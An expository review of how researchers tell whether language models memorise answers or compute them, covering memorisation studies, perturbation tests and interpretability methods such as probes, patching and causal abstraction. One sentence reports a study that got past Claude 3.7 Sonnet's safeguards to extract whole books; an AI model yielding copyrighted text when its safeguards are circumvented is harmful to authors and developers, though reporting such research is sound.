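There are 501,501 pairs of non-negative whole numbers whose sum is at most 1,000. Each sum takes about 10 bits to store, so a table of them all would take about 5 million bits, and Llama3-8B has room for more than 5,000 such tables. A table of subtractions like "226 - 68 =" would be the same size, so the model's capacity gives no reason to think that it calculates 158 instead of recalling it.

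Each extra digit multiplies the number of possible sums by 100, so the picture soon changes.

| Digits in each number | Possible pairs | Bits for the answers | Parameters at 3.6 bits each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 3 | 10⁶ | 11 million | 3 million |
| Up to 4 | 10⁸ | 1.4 billion | 400 million |
| Up to 5 | 10¹⁰ | 180 billion | 49 billion |
| Up to 6 | 10¹² | 21 trillion | 5.8 trillion |
| Up to 20 | 10⁴⁰ | 7 × 10⁴¹ | 2 × 10⁴¹ |

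An 8-billion-parameter model could store the table of sums for four-digit numbers but not for five-digit numbers. For 20-digit numbers, one correct answer to a randomly chosen sum is strong evidence that the model did not look it up. Even if the model used its entire capacity for such sums, it could store only about 430 million of them, and the chance that the chosen sum is among these is roughly 4 in 10³².

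A model too small to store every finished answer must combine smaller pieces in some way, but it may still be using a table. To add numbers of any length on paper, a person needs the sums of single digits, with and without a carried 1. That table has 200 entries, which the person reuses at every column. The model's limited capacity doesn't show whether the combining takes many dependent steps or few, or whether it works for every pair of numbers.

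Similar arithmetic applies to prose. Meta trained Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens, about 500 tokens for every bit that the 8-billion-parameter version could store at this rate. The model therefore can't have kept more than a small fraction of its training text word for word. But at five bits per word, its capacity of 29 billion bits could still hold nearly 6 billion words, or tens of thousands of novels. The model needs some of that capacity for other things, but the limit doesn't rule out that it has stored a particular proof, poem or essay.

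Training may not produce a lookup table even when a model has room for one. When Morris and colleagues trained models on real text instead of random strings, the models memorised until they ran out of capacity. With still more data, they stored less about individual passages and relied more on general patterns. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (Pham, 2026) reports a similar change in diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise. With few training images, the models mostly returned copies of them. As the training set grew, new pictures replaced the copies, though larger models needed more images before this happened. A large language model's training text exceeds its capacity many times over, which favours general patterns overall, but a text that appears hundreds of times may still be worth storing.

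### What counts as memorised

Researchers use "memorisation" for several things, and these differ in how much computation remains to be done at the time of answering.

Verbatim memorisation is the exact reproduction of a training passage. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) uses a common definition. The model is given the first 32 tokens of a passage and chooses the most probable next token each time. The passage counts as memorised if the next 32 tokens all match. The paper studies Pythia, a family of models with public training data, and separates passages that occur more than five times in the data from those that occur at most five times. Both groups contain memorised passages, so heavy repetition is not necessary for memorisation.

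The definition is so strict that a passage can fail it because of a single wrong token. Eichin and colleagues couldn't get the same models to reproduce all 32 tokens for 10 to 20% of the passages that an earlier study had listed as memorised. Only a small fraction of the tokens differed, probably because of tiny numerical differences between their hardware and software and those of the earlier study. Such small errors don't suggest that the models had worked out the passages afresh.

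When a model has memorised a text nearly verbatim, the complexity of its output can differ from that of its internal computation. In *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, a legal article about copyright, Lemley and Cooper (2026) distinguish memorisation, a property of the model's parameters, from extraction, the act of getting the text out. Models usually choose tokens with some randomness, so the same prompt may produce a copy on one attempt and not on another. One failed attempt is therefore weak evidence that the model hasn't memorised a text. Lemley and Cooper cite a January 2026 study in which Ahmed Ahmed and colleagues circumvented Claude 3.7 Sonnet's safeguards and got it to output entire books nearly verbatim.

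Gan and colleagues describe further ways copying can be inexact or hard to recognise. Models can piece a passage together from training texts that only partly overlap, so a passage may be memorised even if the data contains no exact copy of it. Under another definition, a string is memorised if a much shorter prompt can elicit it. This resembles description length, with the prompt as the program and the model as the machine that runs it.

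In template memorisation, the model stores the form of a text and fills in new details. Many school problems have the form "A has x apples and gives y to B. How many are left?" A model that has learned to subtract the second number from the first whenever it sees this form will answer versions that appear nowhere in its training data. It does some computation, but only the subtraction that the template requires, and it will go wrong if someone changes the story so that the numbers have to be added.

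A more general method is harder to classify, because a student who solves an equation with a textbook formula has memorised the formula but still has to apply it. Laura Ruis and colleagues (2024) examined this difference in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They studied two models from the company Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, and estimated how much each of 5 million training documents had influenced each model's answer to each of 80 questions, half factual and half mathematical. The technique approximates how the answer's probability would change if the document had a different weight in training.

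For factual questions, the influential documents differed from one question to the next and often contained the answer. For mathematical questions of the same type, such as finding the slope of a line through two points, the same documents tended to matter whatever the numbers were. These documents seldom contained the answer, but many showed how to get one, as a formula or a piece of code. The 5 million documents the team examined are a small part of the training data, so the rest may contain some of the missing answers. But the same limitation applied to the factual questions, and the team often found those answers.

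This is good evidence that the models computed the slopes rather than retrieving them. They had learned the method from text written by people, but they applied it to new numbers when they answered, as the inference from output to computation requires.

### Searching the training data

The most direct check for a stored answer is to look for it in the training data. OpenAI did this in 2020 for GPT-3, which answered 94% of three-digit subtractions correctly after seeing some examples in the prompt. OpenAI searched the training data for the 2,000 subtractions in its test, written with symbols or in words, and found two. For 2,000 additions, it found 17. The model could have stored every possible answer, as the table of capacities shows, but its training text apparently contained few of them in those forms.

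A search of this kind can miss a lot. The same subtraction might appear in a table of accounts, without a minus sign. Prose is even harder to search for, since a text may contain the same argument in other words or another language. Outsiders usually can't search at all, because most developers don't publish their training data. The Allen Institute for AI does, and in 2025 it released OLMoTrace, a tool that searches trillions of tokens of training text within seconds for exact matches with the outputs of the institute's models.

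Finding a model's output in its training data doesn't prove that the model copied it. Any fluent paragraph contains phrases that someone has written before, and a correct sum will match one in a textbook however the model obtained it. How accuracy varies with the frequency of terms in the training data is somewhat better evidence. Yasaman Razeghi and colleagues (2022) compared the accuracy of GPT-based models on arithmetic with how often the numbers occurred in the training data. On some tasks, accuracy was over 70 percentage points higher for the most frequent tenth of the numbers than for the least frequent tenth. The accuracy of a procedure that works for every number should not depend on how common the number is. The result doesn't show that the models had stored whole answers, though, since they might have had better representations of common numbers.

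### Changing the question

Researchers without access to the training data can alter a question and see whether the model still answers correctly. Someone who has memorised only "226 - 68 = 158" won't be able to answer 227 - 68.

*GSM-Symbolic*, by Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2024), is the best-known test of this kind. They turned 100 school word problems from GSM8K, a popular test set, into templates and generated 50 versions of each, with new names and numbers. Most models did worse on the new versions, though the drop was small for the best ones. Adding a sentence that sounded relevant but didn't affect the answer lowered accuracy more, by up to 65%. The paper suggested that models imitate reasoning steps from their training data instead of reasoning formally.

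The small drops are weak evidence for this. With 100 original questions, a score of 95% has a standard error of about two percentage points, so a difference of one or two points could be chance. New numbers may also make the arithmetic harder. And a model that falls from 95% to 85% still answers most of the new versions correctly, which stored answers cannot explain. The irrelevant sentence did much more harm, but it tests whether a model can ignore distractions, and a system might calculate perfectly well and still pick the wrong numbers.

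Changing the numbers in a problem can't expose a memorised template either, because the template has slots for them. The structure of the problem has to change. In *MATH-Perturb* (2025), Kaixuan Huang and colleagues made two edited versions of each of 279 problems, chosen from the hardest in a collection of competition mathematics. The original method of solution still worked on the first version, but the second was changed just enough that it did not. On the second version, accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points for OpenAI's o1-mini and about 13 for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, both of which write out long chains of thought before they answer. The researchers found cases in which models applied a familiar method without checking whether it still worked, and they describe this as a new form of memorisation. It might also be called carelessness, and part of the drop may be because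 the edited problems are harder.

A more radical test changes the rules. In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues asked GPT-4 to add two-digit numbers in other bases. In base 10, 27 + 62 is 89, but in base 9 it is 100. The model was nearly perfect in base 10 and much worse in base 9. This shows that it did not have a general method for addition that worked in any base. It may still have been calculating in base 10 rather than reciting memorised sums, because a procedure built only for base 10 would fail in the same way. Most adults can add without having memorised every two-digit sum, and they would also struggle in base 9.

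Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Learned or Memorized?*, made the method more systematic for computer code. They tested eight open models on 19 sets of programming tasks, altering each input a little more at every step, and recorded the largest fall in performance between one step and the next. They expected performance to fall suddenly when a model had memorised the answers and gradually when it was using more general abilities. They illustrate this with GPT-4o completing a Shakespeare poem and a recent BBC text. Small alterations soon ruined its completion of the poem, but its performance on the BBC text declined slowly.

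The model StarCoder scored up to 0.8 on this measure for APPS, a set of programming problems, while Qwen2.5-Coder stayed below 0.4 on most sets. StarCoder's high score is consistent with its training data, which is known to have included APPS. But Djiré and colleagues acknowledge that a sharp fall may occur either because a model memorised the original or because it lacks the knowledge to solve the altered version.

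Low scores are also ambiguous. All eight models scored below 0.1 on CVEFixes, a collection of security flaws that many researchers suspected had leaked into training data. Djiré and colleagues suggest that the models may be generalising. But a model that did badly on the original questions would also score low, because its accuracy could not fall much further when the questions were altered. Interpreting a score therefore requires knowing the model's accuracy on the original questions.

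Some drops in accuracy have more than one explanation. Chulin Xie and colleagues (2024) trained models on logic puzzles in which some characters always lie and others always tell the truth. The models learned to solve nearly all the puzzles they had trained on but often failed when one detail changed, as expected if they had memorised the answers. They also got better at puzzles they had never seen. Training had given them both stored answers and some ability to solve new puzzles, so a correct answer to a familiar puzzle could have come from either.

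### Separating memorisation in the parameters

If stored text and general abilities depend on different parts of a network, it should be possible to remove one and keep the other. Eichin and colleagues tried this in Pythia. They traced how each group of parameters had contributed to memorising particular passages, and found that the lower layers contributed most. Altering a small set of influential parameters stopped the finished model from reproducing the passages. In the one-billion-parameter model, the memorised passages stood out from comparable ones within the first 1% of training, before the model had acquired basic grammar. So memorisation can begin before a model has learned all the patterns it can.

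Jack Merullo and colleagues at Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of models, found a way to separate memorisation without first listing the memorised passages. Their method, described in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025), uses the loss, a number that is high when a model predicts a text badly. It considers how sharply the loss curves upwards when the parameters shift slightly in a given direction. The loss on a single memorised passage curves sharply in a few directions, because the model relies on precise parameter values to reproduce that passage.

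But different passages rely on different directions, so a direction that serves only one passage looks almost flat when its curvature is averaged over a large and varied collection of text. Directions that the model uses for all sorts of text stay curved. The team therefore sorted the directions by average curvature, removed the flattest from certain layers and tested what the model could still do.

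After the edit, OLMo 2 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute, could recite only a few per cent of the memorised passages, down from nearly all. Its performance on tests of logical reasoning hardly changed. It could still answer factual questions when the prompt contained the relevant passage, but it got worse at answering them from memory. This is roughly what we would expect if the edit had removed stored content and left more general processing in place.

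Arithmetic also got worse, by about as much as factual recall. The model may have stored the answers to small sums, which its capacity would easily allow, or it may calculate them with parameters it uses for little besides numbers. Those parameters would also look flat on average. Merullo and colleagues favour the broader explanation that arithmetic relies on specialised directions, whether or not the model has memorised individual sums. To tell stored sums from calculated ones, researchers have to look at the model's activations while it works on a particular problem.

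## How activations are read and altered to test a claim about computation

A pupil adding 27 and 64 on paper adds 7 and 4, writes down 1, carries 1 into the tens column and gets 91. The claim that a language model does the same could mean any of three things. The weakest is that the model's activations contain the information that this sum involves a carry. A stronger claim is that the model uses this information to reach 91, and the strongest is that it uses it as the pupil does, by adding one to the tens digit. Researchers test each claim with different methods, and confirming the weakest does not confirm the others.

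### Whether the information is present

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property from a model's activations. To look for the carry, they would run the model on thousands of sums, record the vector h at the last token after a chosen layer, and label each vector "carry" or "no carry". They would then train the probe on some of these vectors and test it on the rest. The simplest kind is a linear probe,

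p = softmax(Ah + b)

where training sets the matrix A and the vector b, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. For a yes-or-no property, a linear probe succeeds if the two groups of vectors lie on opposite sides of a flat boundary. An MLP probe has a layer of neurons in between, so it can learn curved boundaries too.

If a probe is accurate on new sums, the information can be recovered from the activations, but the model may not have computed it. The vector might contain the 7 and the 4 separately, and a flexible probe could learn which pairs of digits add up to ten or more. Hewitt and Liang point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) that a powerful enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from activations that preserve the whole input.

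Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks to estimate how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the probe's own ability to learn the task. Their main example used ELMo, a language model from 2018, and the real task was to assign each word in a text to one of 45 grammatical categories. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random category, which stayed the same wherever the word occurred. Because the categories are random, a probe can learn them only by memorising the category of each word. Selectivity is their term for the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

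| Probe | Real categories | Random categories | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP with 1,000 hidden neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP with 10 hidden neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes did equally well on real grammar, but the large MLP could learn almost any labels, so its 97.3% is poor evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also rank layers differently from accuracy. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer may have scored higher only because individual words are easier to identify from it.

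When selectivity is low, we can't tell what the probe has exploited, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field. The property may still be present. Researchers also disagree about whether random labels are a fair comparison. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), Pimentel and colleagues object that the control task rewards pure memorisation and doesn't resemble language, because it always gives "love" the same label, while in real English the word can be a noun or a verb. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a prompt-based probe scored 74% on random labels. It was the least selective probe in the comparison by Hewitt and Liang's measure, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

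A control aimed at one shortcut is easier to interpret. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether an activation from a chain of thought will help when copied into another run. Activations from early in the chain help more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The paper therefore also trained control probes with the labels shuffled among activations from the same position. All 50 main probes beat their controls, so they were detecting more than position. A comparable check for the carry would be to leave some pairs of final digits, such as 7 and 4, out of the probe's training, because there are only 100 pairs and the probe could otherwise memorise which ones produce a carry.

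The logit lens needs no training. It takes the vector x after some middle layer and applies the steps the model normally applies only after its last layer:

logits = W · norm(x)

Here norm is the model's final rescaling step and W is its final matrix. Applying them to a vector from the middle of the residual stream makes sense because that vector is a partial sum of the final one. If "Texas" gets a high score halfway through a prompt about the capital of Dallas's state, the model's activations at that point favour "Texas" when read in terms of its output vocabulary.

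The lens isn't trained, so it can't have learned the task itself. Its false positives come mainly from words that are merely associated. Dallas and Texas occur together in so much text that a vector for Dallas may point towards "Texas" even if no later step uses that information. The lens can also miss information that middle layers store in a form the final matrix can't read, and in some models it mostly returns the input token when applied to early layers. Researchers can train a correction for each layer, but then they have to ask what the correction has learned, as with a probe. The lens also shows only what a token can express, and no token obviously stands for a carry in addition.

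### Whether the model uses it

Probes and the logit lens read a model's activations without changing them. To find out whether the model uses a piece of information, researchers have to change the activations and see what happens to the output.

Ablation removes one component's contribution. If x is the residual stream after a component has added the vector c, zero ablation replaces x with x − c. Mean ablation replaces x with x − c + c̄, where c̄ is the component's average contribution over many prompts. Researchers measure the effect as the resulting drop in accuracy or in the logit of the right answer.

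Setting a neuron's activation to zero can have a very different effect from setting it to its mean. Suppose the activation is 5 on every prompt. The neuron carries no information about any particular sum, and setting it to its mean would change nothing. But later layers may have adapted to its constant contribution, so setting it to zero could ruin the answer.

A large drop in performance shows that the model currently needs the component, but not what the component does. The model would also get worse at addition if every answer depended on the component, or if removing it pushed the later layers into a state they never encountered in training. Researchers therefore check that other abilities survive the ablation, and that removing a random component of the same size does less harm. A small drop is ambiguous too, because other components sometimes take over the work of the missing one.

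Ablation can also test whether a few components are enough for a task, by removing all the others. Nikankin and colleagues used this test to show that a small share of Llama3-8B's neurons is enough for arithmetic.

Activation patching replaces an activation with its value from another prompt instead of removing it. Researchers run the model on a source prompt and save the activation they are interested in. Then they run it on a base prompt, put the saved value in the same place, and let the rest of the forward pass continue. For a vector h with d numbers, patching number i gives

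h(patched) = (h₁(base), …, hᵢ(source), …, h_d(base))

If the base vector is (0.2, 1.5, −0.7) and the source vector is (0.9, −1.1, 0.4), patching the second number gives (0.2, −1.1, −0.7). Patching at least uses a number that the model produces on a real prompt, while setting the number to zero often doesn't.

With well-chosen prompts, rival explanations predict different outputs. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a pair of prompts that does this for the carry in addition. The base prompt asks for 27 + 64, which has a carry, and the source prompt asks for 18 + 11, which doesn't. If the patch moves only the carry, the model should answer 81, because the tens digits 2 and 6 make 8 with no carry added, and only this answer supports the claim about the carry. If the patched activation has no influence on the answer, the model should still answer 91. If it contains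 the whole answer to the source prompt, the model should answer 29.

Patches often have a partial effect, and researchers can measure it with the logits of two rival answers:

effect = (patched − base) / (source − base)

Each term is the first answer's logit minus the second's. If this difference is 4 on the base prompt, −2 on the source prompt and 1 after patching, the patch has moved it 3 of the 6 units between base and source, an effect of 50%.

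A successful patch shows that changing the activation at the patched location is enough to change the answer, given the rest of the base run. The result is misleading if the patch carries more information than the researchers intended. For example, replacing the whole vector at the last token after the last layer always copies the source prompt's answer, however the model computed it. Patching may also create a combination of activations that never occurs on any real prompt, in which case the change in output may reveal little about how the model normally works.

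### Attribution graphs

Ablation and patching require researchers to know where to intervene. An attribution graph helps them find candidates by diagramming which internal features influenced other features and the output on one prompt. Lindsey and colleagues used this technique on Claude 3.5 Haiku.

Lindsey and colleagues trained a replacement model, in which a much larger set of features takes the place of the MLP neurons. They use these features as the parts of the diagram because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Only a few features are active at a time, and a person can often label one by looking at the texts that activate it, for instance as a feature for Texas. The replacement for Haiku has 30 million features across all its layers.

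1. They run the prompt through Haiku and record which features of the replacement are active at each token.
2. They add error nodes, which make up the difference between the replacement's output and that of Haiku's real MLPs. Nobody can interpret these nodes, but they show how much of the computation the features have missed.
3. They copy the attention patterns, meaning how strongly each token attends to each earlier one, from Haiku's run and hold them fixed.
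4. They calculate how much each feature directly contributes to later features and to the output. With the attention patterns fixed, a contribution is the strength of the feature's activity multiplied by the weight of the connection.
5. They discard features and connections that matter little, and group related features by hand.

Holding attention fixed makes the calculation manageable, but the graph then cannot show why the model attended to Dallas, only that information about Dallas reached the last token. The graph therefore omits the difficult part of a task when that part is choosing which tokens to attend to.

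The graph describes the replacement model, so a path in it is a hypothesis about Haiku. To test it, Lindsey and colleagues suppress or activate groups of features in Haiku itself and check whether the other features and the answer change as the graph predicts. They label and group the features before measuring these effects so that the results can't influence the labels.

Some of the agreement between the interventions and the graph is automatic, as the team acknowledges. The interventions hold activations fixed up to a chosen layer, so effects on features before that layer match the graph's direct effects by construction. Later effects can differ from the graph, either because a mechanism it missed is stronger or because a chain of steps in the replacement model doesn't exist in Haiku. The team therefore gives most weight to changes in Haiku's output. Their evidence that Haiku used Texas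 as an intermediate step between Dallas and Austin comes from a graph and interventions of this kind.

The published cases were selected from the roughly one quarter of prompts on which the graphs gave satisfying insight. The team calls them "existence proofs" and "undoubtedly a biased sample", and even these capture only a small fraction of what the model does. The graphs can therefore show that the model used a mechanism on a particular prompt, but they reveal little about how common that mechanism is. The selection may also favour computations that divide into a few recognisable steps, since these are the ones a person can follow in a graph.

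### Whether the model uses it as the algorithm says

To test the strongest claim, researchers write down the proposed algorithm with its intermediate results as named variables. They then change a variable in the algorithm, make the corresponding change in the network, and compare the outputs. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use this idea to define what it takes for a network to implement an algorithm. The network L implements the algorithm H if

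τ(Run(L with intervention i)) = Run(H with intervention ω(i))

for every intervention i in the chosen set. The map τ translates the network's activations into values of the algorithm's variables, and ω translates changes to the network into changes to the algorithm. In words, changing the network and translating the result gives the same answer as translating the change and making it in the algorithm. The algorithm is then a causal abstraction of the network.

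Their example has four inputs, each 0 or 1. The algorithm checks whether inputs 1 and 2 are equal, checks whether inputs 3 and 4 are equal, and outputs "yes" if the two results agree. The network has two hidden layers of four neurons, and two of the neurons in its first hidden layer compute

ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

Both neurons output zero when inputs 1 and 2 are equal. Otherwise, exactly one is positive, because ReLU sets the other's negative value to zero. Together they correspond to the algorithm's first check.

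On the inputs 0, 0, 0, 0, both pairs are equal, so the algorithm and the network both output "yes". Now we patch those two neurons with their values from the inputs 1, 0, 0, 0. The corresponding change in the algorithm is to set the result of the first check to "unequal". The two checks then have different results, so the algorithm outputs "no", and the network's output also changes to "no". The network and the algorithm match under every such change, so the network gives the algorithm's answers and also responds to changes in its intermediate results as the algorithm would.

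Nobody can try every intervention on a language model. Researchers sample pairs of prompts and report interchange-intervention accuracy, the share of patches after which the model's output matches the algorithm's. They also have to find the variable, which seldom sits in one neuron. A common method, distributed alignment search, trains a map φ that describes the activation vector in new coordinates. The researchers patch one or more of these coordinates and then convert back:

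h(patched) = φ⁻¹(φ(h) with the chosen coordinates replaced)

Training adjusts φ to make as many patched outputs as possible match the algorithm's, so it optimises the same score used to test whether the model implements the algorithm.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues found that this can go wrong when they searched for the carry in Llama 3.1 8B, which gets more than 99% of two-digit sums right. The search failed when φ could only rotate the vector. When φ could also stretch and skew two of the coordinates, patches changed answers as the school method predicts, for example from 91 to 81, which by the usual standard counts as finding the carry.

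But when they examined the two coordinates, they found two separate directions. Sums with and without a carry differed along the first, and moving along the second raised or lowered the answer by ten. The map had combined the two, so swapping the carry information raised or lowered the answer. The team calls such a combination a parasite feature. In the same way, they could make the carry information shift answers by amounts other than ten, which no method of addition requires. In another model, Pythia-1b, they made the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb was singular or plural.

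The team removed the two coordinates to test whether Llama needed them. Accuracy fell from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing two random coordinates left it at 99.1% on average. If both final digits are random, 45% of sums involve a carry, so accuracy should have fallen much further if the model had lost its only record of the carry. Sutter and colleagues note that other components might have compensated, so the ablation is strong evidence but not proof. It also doesn't rule out that Llama represents a carry somewhere else.

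They compared this with a feature the model does use, which makes a verb agree with a singular or plural subject. Ordinary prompts with plural subjects already lay in the region where the model produces plural verbs. But for the carry, all the ordinary prompts lay in a region where the patch had no effect, and only the intervention moved them out of it. A test of this kind is therefore more convincing if the model already uses the feature on unaltered prompts.

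### Objections to the methods

More than one explanation may pass the same test. Méloux, Portet and colleagues demonstrated this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) with networks small enough to examine exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 different circuits within it that computed XOR perfectly without the rest of the network. Each circuit had an average of 536 consistent interpretations as a combination of logic gates, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations. When they instead started from two candidate algorithms, both fitted the network perfectly, in a total of 159 different ways.

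The problem was worse in larger networks. The median number of readings rose from 38 with two neurons in each hidden layer to 910,000 with five. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but adding tasks beyond about four didn't reduce it further. Méloux and colleagues accept that such small networks may be unlike language models, but they think anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger networks should explain why.

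They also suggest that several explanations might be acceptable if each predicts the model's behaviour and helps people control it. Physicists, for example, use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different underlying quantities and make the same predictions. This reply works for some purposes, but not if the question is whether a model computed an intermediate result and the rival explanations disagree about that. That question can still be answered without a unique explanation if every explanation that fits the data includes the intermediate result.

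A more radical objection concerns the maps between networks and algorithms. A variation on the example with four inputs, also from Geiger and colleagues, shows how much depends on the choice of map. Suppose a system computes the final answer directly from all four inputs and separately checks whether inputs 1 and 2 are equal, but nothing depends on this check. We can define "the result of the second check" as whether the separate check agrees with the final answer. This quantity is always correct, and under this description the system implements the algorithm with two checks. This works because changing "the first check" while keeping "the second" constant requires us to change the final answer ourselves.

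In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), Sutter, Minder and colleagues proved that with unrestricted maps, any network that solves a task can be matched to any algorithm for that task. The proof assumes, among other things, that no layer loses information about the input. They also trained very flexible maps on Pythia models with random parameters, using the task of naming the person who receives something in a short story about two people. Interchange-intervention accuracy reached 100%, even though a random network can't do this task.

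The same paper suggests two ways to reduce the danger. One is to test the map on new material. Accuracy was low when the test stories used names that hadn't occurred in the map's training, which suggests that the map had memorised much of what it needed. The other is to allow only linear maps, whose accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's own ability during training. But this assumes that models store information in a form that linear maps can read, which may be false for some kinds. The restriction also isn't a complete safeguard, because the parasite features came from linear maps too.

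Interpretable features are also weak evidence of learned computation. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rebuild activations from a small number of active features, similar to those in an attribution graph. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random parameters. They had a language model write an explanation of each feature, then tested whether the words that activated the feature could be identified from the explanation. In many settings, features from the random copies scored about as well as those from the trained models.

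A random network still passes on much of the structure of the text it receives, so a feature that responds only to the word "Tuesday" can appear without training and is easy to explain. But Heap and colleagues found that features in the later layers of trained models responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, while those in the random copies stayed simple. They recommend that researchers routinely run the same analysis on a random network. The objection is less damaging to experiments that change a model's answer in a predicted way, because a random network has no sensible answer to change.

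There may also be no practical way to find the best explanation. *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2024) proves that finding the smallest circuit that gives the same output as the full network is NP-hard, even for a single input to a plain multi-layer network. No efficient method can therefore solve the problem in every case unless a widely held conjecture is false. Finding a circuit that is guaranteed to be close to the smallest is also infeasible. Trying every possible circuit is impossible in practice, since there are more than 10⁴⁵⁰ ways to choose 200 neurons from one MLP layer of Llama3-8B.

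These results concern the worst case, and their proofs use networks built to encode a hard graph problem. Trained networks may be easier to analyze, and researchers seldom need the smallest circuit when a reasonably small one will do. Still, the results weaken the case for concluding that a computation is complex because a team found no simple mechanism behind the model's answer, since the team may have missed one.

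Some newer methods describe activations in ordinary language. In Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, one language model turns an activation vector into a written description and another tries to rebuild the vector from it. The descriptions can be confabulated, because the model that writes them can use information from its training to add plausible details that the activation doesn't contain. An accurate reconstruction doesn't show that every sentence is true, since the true parts may be enough to rebuild the vector. A fluent description of a model's reasoning is itself a sophisticated output and needs the same kind of checking as any other. Researchers can draw hypotheses from the descriptions and test them by altering the activations.

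### Testing one claim

Together, these methods and objections suggest a procedure for testing a single claim, such as that a model adds 27 and 64 by carrying.

1. **Name the rival mechanisms.** The model might have a stored answer for each pair of numbers. It might also estimate the rough size of the sum and find its last digit separately. A result that all of these predict, such as the answer 91, can't decide between them.

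2. **Find where they predict different activations.** If the model carries, the activations should differ between 27 + 64 and 23 + 64 in the same way as between 38 + 25 and 31 + 25, because only the first sum in each pair has a carry. A table with a separate entry for every sum gives no reason to expect this. A probe or an attribution graph can suggest a layer and a token position to examine, and a probe should be tested on final digits that were not in its training.

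3. **Intervene there.** The researchers choose prompts for which the rivals predict different outputs, as with 81, 91 and 29, and write down the predictions before they run the experiment. They should also remove the supposed carry and see whether sums that need one go wrong while the others survive.

4. **Run controls.** They patch random directions of the same size and repeat the whole search on a network with random parameters. They also search for a variable that no sensible method of addition would use, such as one that lowers the answer by ten whenever the first number is even. If the search succeeds there too, its success with the carry means little. Any map they have trained must also work on sums it hasn't seen.

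5. **Report the share of behaviour explained.** For a circuit, a common measure is

share = (circuit − baseline) / (full model − baseline)

where each term is an accuracy, and the baseline is the accuracy with all the components under study ablated. If the full model gets 99% of sums right, the circuit alone 80% and the baseline is 1%, the circuit accounts for 79/98, or about 81%, of the model's performance. The report should also say how many prompts the team tried and on which ones the method failed. The remaining 19% may come from a different mechanism, from parts of the same one that the circuit leaves out, or from damage done by the ablation.

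## Heuristics and algorithms that give the same answers

Some pupils subtract by taking the smaller digit from the larger in every column. They get 226 − 14 right, but for 226 − 68 they write 242. On a worksheet where no column needs borrowing, their answers look the same as those of a pupil who can borrow. Their method is a shortcut, meaning that it gives the right answer on usual inputs without the steps the task seems to require. Subtraction with borrowing is an algorithm, because it gives the right answer for every pair of whole numbers.

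A heuristic is a simple rule that responds to a pattern in the input and favours certain answers. For example, the rule that an even number minus an even number is even always holds, but it only narrows down the answer. Several heuristics together can single out one answer. Suppose that, for 226 − 68, three rules each add one vote to every number they allow.

| Candidate | Between 150 and 180 | Ends in 8 | Leaves 2 when divided by 3 | Votes |
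|---|---|---|---|---|
| 158 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 168 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 155 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 248 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 242 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

No other number gets three votes. None of the rules uses the result of another, and no step resembles borrowing. A collection of such rules that gave the right answer for every pair of numbers up to 1,000 would count as an algorithm for that range, though it would probably fail outside it.

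### A bag of heuristics in Llama3-8B

Nikankin and colleagues asked whether language models do arithmetic with an algorithm or from memory, and concluded that they do neither. They first looked for the circuit, the subset of components that accounts for the model's arithmetic. For each of the four basic operations, they took 100 prompts that Llama3-8B answers correctly. They then replaced the activations of one component at a time with those from another, randomly chosen prompt, and measured how much this shifted the probabilities of the two prompts' answers. For example, if the original answer was 158 and the other prompt was "21 + 17 =", they measured the shift in the probabilities of 158 and 38.

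Only a few attention heads mattered, and each copies information from one position, a number or the operator, to the equals sign. The MLPs had more effect. The first MLP matters at the positions of the numbers and the operator, and the MLPs in the second half of the network matter at the equals sign. Probes could read the answer accurately only at the equals sign and only from layer 16 onwards. The first half of the network therefore seems to gather the two numbers and the operation, and the later MLPs seem to turn them into 158.

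When the team set everything outside the circuit to its average, the circuit kept 96% of the full model's performance, averaged over the four operations. The team measured performance as the logit of the right answer divided by the highest logit of any token, so the 96% is not a share of correct answers. A circuit that gave 157 a slightly higher logit than the right answer, 158, would still score close to 1.

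The 200 neurons per layer that are enough for each operation total 3,200 over the last 16 layers. The team plotted how strongly each neuron responds to every pair of numbers, and many of the plots showed a pattern that a person can describe. One neuron in layer 24 responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and its output vector raises the logits of the numbers in that range. For example, "226 - 68 =" activates it, which slightly raises the logits of 158 and nearby numbers. Other neurons respond to results with a certain remainder or a certain pattern of digits. Some respond to only one of the two numbers, for instance when the first is even. These often pass information to later layers instead of favouring particular answers, so the heuristics are not all independent.

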